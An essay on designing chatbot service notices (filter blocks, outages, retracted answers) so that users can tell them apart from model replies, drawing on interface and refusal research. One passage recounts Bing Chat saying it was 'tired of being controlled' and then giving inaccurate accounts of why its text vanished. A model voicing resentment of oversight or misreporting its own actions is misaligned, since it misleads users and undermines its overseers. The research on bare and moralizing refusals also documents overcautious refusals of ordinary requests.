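In *Human Factors Experiments in Designing Interactive Systems* (1979), Shneiderman suggested replacing "ERROR 435-NUMBERS ARE ILLEGAL" with "MONTHS ARE ENTERED BY NAME", and "SYNTAX ERROR" with "UNMATCHED RIGHT PARENTHESIS". The new messages are hardly longer, but the reader can act on them. He also argued that people who are afraid of failing may remember less and work worse, so a frightening message makes the next mistake more likely. He thought it was a bad idea to tell users not to be nervous, and that clear instructions in familiar words would help them more.

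Shneiderman (1982) pointed out in *Designing computer system messages* that new users know a computer only through the messages on its screen or printer. He complained about violent messages ("FATAL ERROR, RUN ABORTED"), vague ones ("ILLEGAL CMD") and obscure codes ("IEH2191"). Chatbot equivalents would be "Conversation terminated" (violent), "Something went wrong" (vague) and "Error 529", which means nothing to anyone who hasn't read Anthropic's documentation.

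*Human factors studies with system message styles* (Shneiderman, 1981) summarizes, in a short abstract, five studies that used errors from a text editor and a compiler. More specific, positive and clear messages could improve users' satisfaction and how quickly they corrected their errors. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The users in these studies had made mistakes they could fix, whereas someone whose message reaches an overloaded server has done nothing wrong. The results therefore apply better to a filter block, where editing the message may help, than to an outage.

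Smith and Mosier's *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software*, from the 1980s, recommends using the same word for the same thing everywhere, including on the controls. If the button is labeled "Try again", the notice shouldn't ask the user to "regenerate the response". If three notices mention a "safety check", a "content filter" and a "moderation system", a user could reasonably think that three programs are reading the conversation.

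### The dispute over "I"

Shneiderman's objection to "I" began with a bank terminal that greeted customers with "HOW CAN I HELP YOU?" He found the greeting appealing at first but annoying after some use. He thought customers come to see the imitation of a human teller as a deception and wonder how else the bank has deceived them. He also quoted Jerome Ginsburg, who wrote design guidelines for an insurance company. Ginsburg thought nothing did more damage than operators' conviction that their terminals were in control or had "a mind of their own".

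*A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (Shneiderman, 1993) developed the objection further. An introduction to one of Shneiderman's articles from that year says his main reason was that people want direct and immediate control over computers, which is different from how they deal with other people. He argued from experience with interfaces, and the bank terminal was an example, not an experiment.

ChatGPT revived the dispute. Within months of its release, Munger (2023) called for a ban in *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*. Hermans (2026) repeated the call in a Dutch newspaper, in *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots*. England has gone furthest with tools for schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for them. According to Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, the department advises that conversational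 learning tools should not refer to themselves as "I". The department is concerned that children may form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

Hill (2025), in *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?*, interviewed people on both sides of this question. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, said that anything that speaks refers to itself as "I". She also saw a risk in making a model too much like a tool, because tools don't object to bad ideas. She wants Claude to be able to explain why it doesn't want to comply with some requests. Shneiderman called humanlike chatbots "a deceit". Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, blamed the performance of empathy rather than the pronoun, because that performance leads some users to become deeply attached to a machine. In October 2026 she told Wired that humanlike chatbots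 had become "dangerously enmeshed" with people, according to MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*.

An experiment supports Turkle's point about the pronoun. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 1,530 American adults use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "The system", in text alone or in text and speech. The pronoun made no difference to how humanlike or trustworthy the chatbot seemed, while adding a voice made it feel more human, as Hills and Henkel report. One null result doesn't settle the question, and the study measured impressions of the chatbot as a whole rather than asking people who wrote a particular line.

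The dispute is easier to settle for service notices, because Askell's defense of "I" doesn't cover them. In a model refusal, "I" refers to the model that generated the words, but in a filter notice it refers to nothing, because the classifier doesn't write the notice. A notice should therefore leave out "I", even in a product whose model uses it in every reply.

Changing "I can't help with that" to "The system can't help with that" does not make the message's source any clearer, because the model is part of the system too. In 2023 Shneiderman saw ChatGPT turn down a request with the words "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He wanted the message to "clarify responsibility" and proposed one stating that GPT-4 "has been designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond" to such requests. That wording describes a model refusal well, but after a filter block it would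 wrongly attribute the block to the model.

### Who is sorry?

Some people who want better error messages would still let them sound human. Norman (2014), in *Error Messages Are Evil*, described trying to give a file on an Apple computer a long name that began with a dot. Apple reserves such names for system files, so the computer rejected the name and discarded what he had typed. His proposed replacement message starts with "Sorry", explains the rule and leaves the name in place for editing. He called such messages "collaborative", but thought it would be even better to mention the rule before the user starts typing.

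There is some experimental support for apologies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kim and Song (2021) and Mahmood and colleagues (2022), who found that apologizing and taking responsibility after a failure can affect how much users trust an AI system and how they rate it. These experiments concern systems that apologize for their own mistakes, whereas the writer of a service notice first has to work out whose mistake it was.

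"I'm sorry" makes the model seem at fault. "Sorry" alone will probably have the same effect in a chat window. "We're sorry" is accurate if the company's servers have failed, since it comes from the people responsible for them. It makes less sense after a filter block that may have been correct, or when the user's own Wi-Fi has dropped. Norman's example also suggests that the apology is the least valuable part of his message, since someone who has just lost a long question about a custody hearing would rather have the question back than an apology.

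An apology is also a poor way to distinguish a notice from a reply. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. A stock "I'm sorry, but I can't" would have looked like the models' own refusals in 2024 and might stand out now, but the next generation of models could start apologizing again.

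### What studies of refusals can teach

The most relevant research on chatbots concerns model refusals. In an early study, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared refusal styles. According to Li and colleagues' summary, users found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than replies that gave information or pointed somewhere else.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, built on that work with 480 American participants, each of whom rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840. For every question the researchers assigned a purpose. Someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might be looking for jokes to offend people with. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response:

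| Response | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration: "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details and without an open refusal |
| Full compliance | Answers the question |

Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with bad intentions. Direct refusals lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again the most. Partial compliance lowered every positive rating by less than half as much. Giving a reason worked slightly better than redirection, particularly for transparency. The study used single questions with prepared answers, and nobody could check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles.

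A service notice should not copy the winning style, partial compliance. A classifier can't partly answer a question, and partial compliance depends on the user not noticing that anything was held back, which Zheng and colleagues describe as creating an illusion of compliance. A notice exists to make the interruption visible. The finding is more useful earlier, when the app decides what to do after a block. If another model can give a safe, general answer about household cleaners, a labeled reply from that model will probably serve the parent better than any notice.

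The result for refusals with a reason applies more easily to notices, because a notice can give a reason too. Zheng and colleagues also found that the type of response strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after accounting for the assigned purpose. Since the researchers had chosen the responses, this suggests that people judge a request partly by the reaction it gets. A parent who asks about cleaning products and reads "I can't help with that", with no reason given, may conclude that the question was improper.

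The reason given in a message can also suggest who is to blame. In research on how people turn each other down, the explanation determines who seems responsible. Li and colleagues drew on this research for a study in which they sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They used another model to classify the refusals, after checking it against human labels.

| Reason given | Who seems responsible | Share of refusals |
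|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is wrong or harmful | The person asking | 70% |
| None | Nobody in particular | 23% |
| Policy: rules forbid it | Whoever made the rules | 6% |
| Inability | The speaker | 1% |

Zappavigna (2026) found that moralizing refusals explicitly treat the user's request as improper or unacceptable. That may be defensible when someone asks how to hurt people. But policy is the accurate explanation for a filter block, because people at the company wrote a rule and a program applied it. Models hardly ever give that kind of reason, so a team that asks a model to draft its filter notices, or copies the tone of its refusals, is likely to end up with notices that moralize.

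Neither study measured whether people knew where a message came from. Zheng and colleagues' examples of refusals are all in the first person, so they didn't compare "I can't" with "A filter stopped this". Li and colleagues encountered filter blocks in about 2% of their responses, or roughly 64 cases, but noted that these blocks are not in the model's voice and excluded them from the analysis. They also studied only the models' words, not users' reactions. Research on refusals therefore gives decent evidence that bare messages annoy people and reason to suspect that moral ones shame them, but we can only infer that wording affects whether people mistake a message's source.

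### The five parts of a notice

These findings, together with the earlier ones about why malfunctions seem intentional, suggest five pieces of information that a notice should contain.

The message should begin by naming what acted, for example "An automatic filter", "The connection" or "The service". Otherwise, readers will probably blame the model. Words like "classifier" and "router" are too technical. If no person was reading the conversation, "automatic" is worth including so that readers don't think someone was.

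The next part of the message describes what happened, in the past tense and limited to this one event. "Stopped this reply" is therefore better than "Can't discuss this", which describes a lasting attitude.

The notice should also state whether the event had anything to do with the user's content. The failure report described earlier has a field for this, with the values yes, no and unknown. Even a "yes" needs careful wording, because most of the people who see a filter notice may have done nothing wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one message in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of all others. Out of a million messages, it correctly blocks 950 and wrongly blocks 4,995. A notice reading "Your message violates our policy" would be false for 84% of the people who saw it, even though the filter makes few mistakes by most standards.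 A better notice would be "A filter stopped this message", which is true in every case.

The fourth piece is what the app kept and what it lost. A user who sees half an answer vanish will want to know whether their question, files and the rest of the chat are gone too. If the app removed the text on purpose, it should say so, since Eugene Torres called an unexplained disappearance "magically deleted". Most cause codes don't cover what was kept or lost, so the app has to check its own storage. After an agent fails, this part of the notice should also list any actions the agent had already completed, such as a payment.

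The message ends with what the user can do next, in the same words as the buttons. If the app will retry by itself, it is fine to tell users they don't need to do anything, which keeps them from clicking the same button repeatedly.

A message with all five parts takes about 30 words, which is a lot on a phone. A designer can leave out anything the user can already see, such as the fact that their message is still in the input box. The name of what acted should be the last part cut, because without it the reader has to guess what was responsible.

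### "I'm unable to produce a response"

ChatGPT users saw this line in 2024 when the filter for names such as David Mayer stopped a chat. Nearly every word in it is misleading, although it sounds neutral and polite.

"I" points to the model, although the filter appears to have been in the surrounding product.

The present-tense "'m" ("am") describes the event as a condition with no beginning or end, so the reader can't tell whether to wait a minute, start a new chat or give up.

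The word "unable" placed responsibility for the failure on the model by implying that it couldn't produce the name, when it could. Readers who noticed that other names worked would soon suspect that "unable" meant "forbidden" and wonder who had forbidden it.

"To produce" suggests that no reply ever existed. If the user saw half a sentence on the screen a moment earlier, the notice will look like a lie.

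"A response" has no limits. "This response" would confine the problem to one message, whereas "a response" could mean any reply to anything.

The sentence also leaves out that the user's message contained the trigger, what happened to the rest of the chat, and what might work instead. A better version, at 28 words instead of six, would be: "An automatic filter ended this chat because it matched a name. The rest of the chat is still here. You can start a new chat without the name." If the company had a legal reason not to mention the match, it could drop that clause and still name the filter.

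### Six notices rewritten

The notices in the left column of this table are invented and slightly exaggerated. Those in the right column assume that the app has a cause code and has checked what it saved.

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filter block | "I'd rather not continue with this." | "An automatic filter stopped this reply, and we removed the unfinished part. The cause may be your message, a file or the reply itself, and filters make mistakes. You can edit your message or try another model." |
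| False alarm | "Potential violation detected. Your request is now cleared." | "An automatic check delayed this reply and found no problem. Nothing is missing, and you don't need to do anything." |
| Overload | "I'm a bit overwhelmed right now! 😅" | "The service has too many requests, so this reply did not start. Your message didn't cause this and is still here. Try again in a few minutes." |
| Lost connection | "Sorry, I lost my train of thought." | "This device lost its connection before the reply finished. What you wrote didn't cause this. The part that arrived is still here. Reconnect, then press Try again." |
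| Outage | "I'm taking a little break. Back soon!" | "We're sorry. The service has been down for all users since 14:10. Your saved chats are still there. The status page has updates." |
| Usage limit | "I think that's enough for today." | "You have used all the messages in your plan until 18:00. The limit counts messages, whatever they are about. This chat is still here, and a smaller model can reply now." |

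The false alarm notice is the hardest of these to write. An app can announce a false alarm only after a check has finished and found nothing, or after a person has reviewed a block and reversed it. At the time of an ordinary filter block, nobody knows whether the filter was right, so the notice must still be true if the filter was wrong. This is why it includes "filters make mistakes". That wording also avoids accusing the many innocent readers, though a company may worry that it encourages people to dispute blocks. If a review later finds that the block was a mistake, the company should send an apology in its own name.

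The app may show "What you wrote didn't cause this" only when the failure report gives the value "no" for the user's content. If the sentence appears even once after a real filter block, and a user discovers this by rewording the question, that user will no longer believe it. People who have seen it in every overload notice may also take a notice without it as a hint that their words were to blame. The "cause unknown" notice therefore needs to state plainly that the app received no reason.

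The outage notice uses "for all users" instead of denying that the message is personal. Readers are unlikely to think a message is meant for them in particular when everyone else has received it. If only some users are affected, the notice should read "for some users", even though this is less reassuring.

The usage-limit notice is the easiest one to get wrong by making it friendly. If a user reaches the limit of their price plan and reads "I think that's enough for today", the message could sound like a concerned friend, and a lonely user may feel that the chatbot has grown tired of them.

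### Verbs, faces and jokes

Verbs such as "decided", "wants" and "refuses" attribute a motive to the program. The robot experiments described earlier suggest why this is risky: people saw more agency in a machine whose behavior implied that it wanted to win. Losing half an answer already looks deliberate to a user, and the message "The assistant decided to stop" adds a motive. "Refuses" has a further drawback, because models do refuse some requests, and a product that also uses the word for filter blocks can't use it to distinguish the two.

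*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) suggests finding alternative wording by describing what people build or use a system to do, assigning agency to people instead of systems, and avoiding metaphors about thinking. Bender and Inie admit that the results can be longer and clunky. A quick check for a notice is to replace the chatbot with a circuit breaker and see whether the sentence still sounds normal, as "The circuit breaker cut the power" does. "Stopped", "blocked", "matched", "timed out" and "reached the limit" all pass this check, but "didn't feel comfortable" fails.

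If a message leaves out the actor, as in "Your request was declined", the reader will probably assume that the model did the declining, even though the message contains no mental verb. Words borrowed from policing or violence, such as "violation", "detected", "suspicious" and "terminated", can make a routine event sound like an accusation or a threat, and "detected" may be especially upsetting to a user who already feels watched.

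A face emoji can make an error notice look like a message from the model, and a sweating or crying face also suggests that the model has feelings about the error. A warning triangle or broken-link icon is safer because it represents an event.

A joke in a chat window will seem to come from the model. It can make a short delay less irritating, but the writer can't know whether the reader is planning a birthday party or asking about a biopsy, and even a good joke is tiresome the fifth time. Shneiderman's studies favored a "positive" tone, by which he meant constructive rather than humorous, and he gave "UNMATCHED RIGHT PARENTHESIS" as a helpful message. Translation is another problem. The Microsoft style manual for technical writing warns that people from different cultures may interpret humanlike metaphors differently, and that not all readers will grasp where a metaphor ends. For example,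 "I lost my train of thought" is slightly alarming to a reader who doesn't know the idiom and takes it literally.

Mysterious messages such as "Hmm, something's not right here" or "Some questions are best left for another day" give readers no evidence about what happened, and people are most likely to see an agent they already expect when they have no evidence. This style is the most tempting one for a company that would rather not explain itself, because it lets the company avoid committing to anything. "This reply stopped, and the app received no reason" gives just as little information about the cause, but it tells readers that the app has no explanation, rather than implying that one is being kept secret.

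### When the user is in distress

An accurate notice can still do harm. The notice "An automatic filter stopped this reply. You can edit your message or try another model" is right for a question about bleach. But if someone writes that they can't go on and the reply stops after one sentence, the same notice amounts to a request to phrase their despair differently.

Model refusals can already make users in distress feel judged. Li and colleagues found that models were at their most caring when refusing requests related to suicide and self-harm, yet about 40% of these refusals still described the request as wrong. People who want to hurt themselves often already feel shame and blame themselves, and under British clinical guidance professionals should avoid judging them. Li and colleagues also cite Ni and Yang (2025) for the concern that an abrupt refusal in a sensitive conversation may make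 a person feel rejected or ashamed. Nobody has shown that service notices have this effect, but a stock notice in the middle of such a conversation is at least as abrupt as a refusal.

Often the best notice is none at all. If the product can pass the conversation to a model suited to such topics, the person gets an answer instead of an interruption. When a stop is unavoidable, the order of the parts should change. Help from a human comes first, and the technical explanation follows in a short sentence:

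"If you might be in danger now, call [emergency number]. To talk to a person at any hour, call or text [crisis line]. An automatic check stopped the last reply. What you wrote is still here."

The company has to fill in the numbers for the user's country and should store them on the device so that they are still available during an outage. Telling the person to calm down would repeat the mistake Shneiderman warned about, so the notice leaves that out. The words "might be" let readers judge their own situation. By contrast, some of the refusals that Li and colleagues examined implied that users who asked for help with a crime had urges or a mental illness. Li and colleagues point out that such concern can be as judgmental as open criticism.

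The notice should not say "I'm here for you", even though a person in crisis may well want to read it. The filter is not supporting anyone, and it has just cut off the model that was. The line is also the kind of performed empathy that Turkle objects to, at a moment when the person may depend on it. "We want you to get help from someone who can talk with you now" is warmer than a bare phone number, and the people who run the service can honestly say it. The notice must also not claim that someone has been alerted or is reading the conversation unless that is true, because a person who believes help is on its way may stop looking for it.

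If an app adds a crisis line to its server overload notice only when the user is writing about suicide, the user may decide that their messages caused the failure. One solution is to leave the overload notice unchanged and show the phone numbers in a separate notice below it. Another is to put a small link to crisis support in every outage or overload notice, whatever the user was writing about. Most people will ignore the link, but it will reach those whose messages no classifier would have recognized as a cry for help.

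## Where and when the message appears

A carefully worded filter notice can still pass for a reply if the app prints it in the chatbot's speech bubble.

### Outside the speech bubble

The bubble is one of several cues that a message comes from the model. Others are the typeface, the chatbot's name or icon, the buttons for copying or rating the reply, and the way the text appears piece by piece. If an app shows pulsing dots and then types out a stock line word by word, the model seems to be composing a sentence that an employee wrote months ago. A notice should appear all at once, without the dots, the icon or the rating buttons.

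Adding one sign that a message comes from the system may not be enough if other signs still suggest that the model wrote it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. One of them, ByteDance's Doubao, shows a pop-up suggesting a change of subject when a filter blocks an answer, but it also prints the filter's refusal as a normal reply. After the pop-up disappears, only the refusal remains.

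The best place for a notice depends on what failed. If a message never left the device, the app can mark the user's bubble "Not sent", as phone messaging apps do. That would have cleared up the case in which ChatGPT seemed to start a conversation by itself. If a reply stopped partway, the notice belongs in a full-width strip where the text breaks off. An outage doesn't concern a particular message, so its notice fits better in a banner above the conversation, with a link to the status page. The company should run that page on separate servers, or the page may go down with the chatbot.

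Every notice also needs a fixed label, such as "Notice from the app", always in the same position. Square corners, an outline and a plain icon help people spot a notice quickly, but they disappear when someone copies the conversation into an email, leaving only the label to identify the notice. These rules are inferences from research such as the moving-dots experiment and may not hold for chat windows.

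### Notices for people who cannot see the layout

A border or a change of color doesn't help people who use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, forbid designers to rely on color alone. They also require status messages to include code that lets a screen reader announce them without moving the user's place on the page.

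Web developers can choose between two such codes. With `status`, the screen reader normally waits for a pause before it announces the message, while with `alert` it interrupts. Most service notices can wait, but an interruption makes sense for a crisis line, or when an agent has stopped partway through a payment. With either code, the label should come first so that the listener knows the source before hearing the message.

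Screen readers may not tell users that text has been removed. Developers can mark a chat history with the ARIA role `log`, which by default makes screen readers announce additions but not removals. If an answer is removed while it is being read aloud, a blind user may hear half of it, then silence, and find a different sentence when they go back to check. The app has to announce the removal in a separate message.

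Pop-ups that close after a few seconds are a poor choice for error, filter and outage messages. Someone who enlarges the screen may be looking at another part of it, and someone using a screen reader may not reach the pop-up before it closes.

### Answers that vanished

Retraction, the removal of text that a user has already begun to see, is the hardest event to present well because the user knows that an answer existed and was removed. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) provides a well-known example from a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023.

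Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", and it had answered that it was "tired of being controlled by the Bing team". He then asked what destructive acts this self might enjoy. A list appeared and vanished, and a line beginning "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic" took its place. The same kind of thing happened at least twice more. Each time, Roose asked about it in different words:

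| How Roose put the question | How the chatbot answered |
|---|---|
| He asked to see the answer it had "made and then deleted" | Showing it would be against its rules |
| He asked why it had stopped answering | It had "felt uncomfortable" |
| He asked which line had "triggered a safety override" | It did not know, and a system monitors and filters its output |

The first two answers are based on the premise that the chatbot deleted its own text. Only the question that mentioned a safety mechanism got an answer about one. A user who had never heard of output filters would probably have asked one of the other questions and been told that the chatbot censors itself out of fear or discomfort.

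Roose knew about filters, and wrote in his column that Microsoft's safety filter "appeared to kick in". Yet a note in his transcript describes one of the removals by saying that Bing "then stops itself". The screen encourages that description, because the text disappears from the chatbot's side of the conversation and a first-person apology replaces it. The timing made things worse, because a deletion that follows a complaint about being controlled looks like proof of the complaint.

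Many more people saw retractions in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide. McCarthy (2025), in *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship*, asked the chatbot what happened in Beijing on June 4, 1989. It began to describe a "military crackdown", but then a suggestion to chat about math, coding and logic replaced the text. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, got a 662-word answer in English on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. Within seconds, it was replaced by "Let's talk about something else." Several other long answers disappeared about two seconds after they were complete. Li advised readers to save their answers quickly.

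*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a later test in which DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates. The whole list vanished after the letters "Liu" appeared, the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name.

Reporters often described these events as things the chatbot did or had done to it. McCarthy wrote that "the bot erases its own answer". Tangermann's headline, *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre*, adds that the chatbot then "Gets Caught by Built-In Censorship System", as if it had been trying to evade the censor. The model generated a likely answer, and a separate filter removed it. This was censorship, so readers of such accounts are right to suspect that someone wanted the text gone, but the deletions don't show that the model was trying to tell them anything.

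When a filter in DeepSeek's app blocked a question before the model could answer, the app showed no warning or label, so users had little to help them tell the block from a model refusal. Ablove and colleagues had to decrypt the traffic between the browser and the company's servers to distinguish them. DeepSeek's models also avoid some subjects without any filter. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to the company's V3 model, which refused 48 and gave 1,296 stock answers that were favorable to China and did not address the question.

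A March 2025 study put 80 sensitive questions to five chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asking each version five times. Alibaba's Qwen replaced one answer with a notice that first reported a connection problem and then warned of inappropriate content, giving two causes for one event. Baidu's chatbot sometimes displayed only a word or two of an answer that had arrived in full, which looks like a bug. In other cases it left the whole answer on the screen and added a suggestion to change the subject.

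Filters that check answers are also inconsistent. In 349 cases, a chatbot's output filter blocked the answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. Someone who repeats a question may therefore get a full answer the second time, or lose one that stayed on the screen the day before. In the gadget experiments described earlier, people saw more of a mind in gadgets that behaved unpredictably. Ablove and colleagues did not study how users interpreted the inconsistent blocking.

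### What it costs to check first

Retraction happens because companies want to show text before they have finished checking it. Some invented but realistic numbers show what they gain. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and an answer is 600 tokens long, or about 450 words. Generating it takes 12 seconds. If the check itself takes no time, the choices are these:

| Method | First words appear | Unchecked text stays visible for |
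|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer, then check it | After 12 seconds | No time |
| Hold and check each block of 100 tokens | After 2 seconds | No time |
| Show text at once, check every 100 tokens | Immediately | Up to 2 seconds |
| Show text at once, check only at the end | Immediately | Up to 12 seconds |

Checking blocks before display delays the start by two seconds but barely slows the reader after that. A person reading about four words a second needs 19 seconds for a block of 100 tokens, and the next block is ready two seconds after the first. If an answer disappears after 12 seconds, the same reader has read about 48 words, roughly a tenth of it, and can only guess at the rest.

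Current products offer both approaches. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, describes filters that check 200 tokens at a time. By default, the user receives each chunk before it is checked. Developers can have the check run first, but at 50 tokens a second the user would then wait about four seconds for the first words.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the opposite default, in which the service holds text back until the filters have checked it. The guide recommends this for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The alternative displays text at once and sends the stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, which takes about five seconds at the same speed. Developers had to apply for approval to use that option when Microsoft (2023) introduced it, but it is now open to all customers. The guide advises them to have their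 apps redact text that has already appeared.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often the filter acts. If it blocks five replies in 1,000, a two-second delay on every reply makes users wait 2,000 seconds in total, or 400 seconds for each retraction prevented. A company could instead delay replies only when the input classifier gives a borderline score. If that applies to 100 of the 1,000 replies, and those include four of the five blocks, the wait falls to 50 seconds for each retraction prevented.

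The drawback of this saving is that answers about a divorce might start two seconds later than answers about recipes. Some users would notice and might conclude that the model hesitates over painful subjects. A progress label such as "Checking this reply" would at least show them the real reason for the wait.

### Stopping, removing and leaving a marker

Users can still see an answer stop partway when the app holds text back. If the fourth block of an answer fails the check, the user already has the three blocks that passed. The app can leave them on the screen and put a notice where the text ends. This is less alarming than a retraction because nothing the user has read disappears, and the remaining text may be useful.

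However, text that passed the filter can look worse after more text arrives. The first steps of a dangerous recipe may be harmless until the last ingredient appears. NVIDIA's filters carry over 50 tokens from one block to the next, which helps when a sentence spans two blocks but not when a recipe began 300 tokens earlier. Some providers, including Anthropic, also require removal.

Removing text after it has appeared on screen is a weak safeguard. The user may have read it or taken a screenshot, and the data has already reached their device. Ablove and colleagues found that the blocked answers in DeepSeek and Qwen traffic were on average nearly as long as complete ones. If a company considers a text too dangerous to show for even a few seconds, it has to hold the text back.

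If an app does remove text, it should leave a lasting marker in the same place, such as "An automatic filter removed about 40 words here." The marker confirms that the answer existed, so users don't have to doubt their memory or search for a hidden meaning as Eugene Torres did when a message disappeared from his screen. The marker should replace the text all at once, because if letters disappear one by one from the end, it looks like someone is deleting a sentence they regret.

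A marker also shows people exactly where the filter acted, and some will use that to look for a way around it. Giving the approximate length but not the offending phrase makes the marker less useful to them. For most products, it makes sense to hold back text in borderline cases, show other replies immediately, and mark every removal.

### What stays in the conversation

A notice should still be in the chat when the user comes back. Otherwise, someone who opens the chat the next day finds an unanswered question or half an answer, with no explanation. A lasting notice also gives users something to show support staff or a relative. If it stays at the point where the failure happened, it can help them work out whether their message was the cause.

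A notice that is kept may still need updating. "The service is down" may be false an hour later, so the notice should include a time and change to the past tense when the outage ends. If a retry succeeds, the app can shrink the original notice to one small line. If a review finds that a filter block was a mistake, the correction should appear beside the block, where the user will see it.

Leaving notices in the chat can also do harm. People share devices, and a filter notice beside a question about sexuality or an abusive partner may draw the attention of someone the user is hiding that question from. Someone who was in despair last week may reread the chat and take an old notice as a rebuke. The heavy user imagined earlier, with one technical failure a day, would have 30 notices after a month, and a person who already suspects a hidden message could search them for patterns.

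Users should be able to hide or delete any notice. Notices about technical errors can collapse once the error is resolved, while markers for removed text stay until the user dismisses them. The visible notice should not name a sensitive category such as self-harm. When someone shares a conversation through a link, the app should ask whether to include the notices. These recommendations are judgments about likely harm and may need to change once companies have studied how people use old notices.

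### Voice products

On a device without a screen, only sound can set a notice apart from a reply, and an unexplained sound can be alarming. In early 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers reported that Alexa, the voice assistant, was laughing for no apparent reason. NPR's *Alexa, please stop laughing* (2018) quotes one owner who had been trying to turn off some lights that kept coming back on. After the third request, Alexa "stopped responding and instead did an evil laugh". The German broadcaster DW reported that users had eerie feelings about what the device "might be plotting".

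Amazon told Fortune (2018) that in rare cases Alexa mistakenly heard the command "Alexa, laugh". The company replaced that phrase with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is harder to mishear, and had Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing.

The new command made mistakes less frequent, and the spoken introduction made the remaining ones easier to understand by showing that the device was responding to what it had registered as a request. An error notice could not have done this, because the software had registered a request for a laugh and carried it out, so it detected no error. When a device can mishear a command, it helps if the device states the command before carrying it out.

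Amazon's account may not cover every case. A user quoted in Language Log's *Alexa laughs* said the speaker "didn't chime as if we had accidentally triggered her to wake". The user may have missed the chime, or the cause may have been different. Either way, the remark shows that people learn what such sounds mean and notice when one is missing.

Short tones are useful for service notices because they do not sound like speech and need no translation. But they cannot convey a cause or a next step, and few people will remember what more than two or three of them mean. A tone followed by a short spoken notice works better, with the same text shown on screen if the device has one.

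The spoken part should use a different voice from the model's, because an interruption in the same voice sounds like the model changing its mind. But a second voice can sound like another person, perhaps a supervisor who has been listening in, and that could frighten someone who already feels watched. Opening with "Automatic notice" reduces this risk, as does speaking plainly, without sighs, laughter or sympathy.

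Speech also cannot be retracted once someone has heard it. Checking first adds less delay in voice products that generate text and then convert it to sound. Suppose the filter checks a first block of 25 tokens, which takes half a second to generate. Those 25 tokens are about 19 words, or more than seven seconds of speech, and in that time the model can generate over 350 more tokens for the filter to check. This advantage shrinks in systems that generate sound directly, at close to the speed of speech.

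Users notice a delay of even half a second in a spoken conversation. The gap between human speakers is typically about a fifth of a second, and a longer one can suggest reluctance or disapproval. A caller who asks a chatbot "Was it my fault?" and hears three seconds of silence may take the silence as the answer, when the cause could be a slow server, a lost connection or a microphone that missed the question. A soft repeating sound after the first second shows that the system is still working, and if the wait continues, a spoken notice should give the reason. The device has to store both the sound and the notice so that it can play them without a connection.

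Dropped audio can change what a reply means. If the word "not" is lost from "Do not mix bleach with ammonia", a parent who asked about cleaning products hears the opposite of the warning. After a dropout, the app should play its tone, state that some audio was lost and repeat the whole sentence. It is better to mute badly distorted sound, because a stretched or broken voice can sound as if it is in pain.

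## How much of the system to explain, and whose decision to name

A label such as "Notice from the app" means little to someone who thinks the app and the model are the same thing. Recent interviews suggest that many people picture a chatbot as a single speaker, so a notice may have to explain a little about the system as well as report what happened.

### A speaker with no company behind it

For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people in the United States go through most of a hotel booking with both Gemini and ChatGPT, then draw where their information went. For Gemini, 12 people included Google. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew a route from themselves to the chatbot and then to the travel site Expedia, and nobody included OpenAI. The study was about privacy, so the drawings show where people think their data goes, not necessarily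 whom they would blame for an error. But someone who pictures only a chatbot and a travel site has little else to blame when OpenAI's filter stops a reply.

Users may also blame themselves. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside a web browser. When it failed to find what they wanted, they often decided they had written a bad prompt. In a mild case of reading hidden signals into a reply, one participant took an ordinary news summary as a sign that Copilot had a view on the story but was "not allowed" to express it, so it "just sneaks in an article" instead.

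More encouragingly, most participants in the same study thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarizes what it finds, which is close to how it works. Copilot had shown a short line before each answer, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", and Seymour and colleagues noticed that participants' descriptions echoed those lines. No participant mentioned using Microsoft's guidance on writing prompts. People may therefore learn more about a system from short messages shown while they use it than from a help page.

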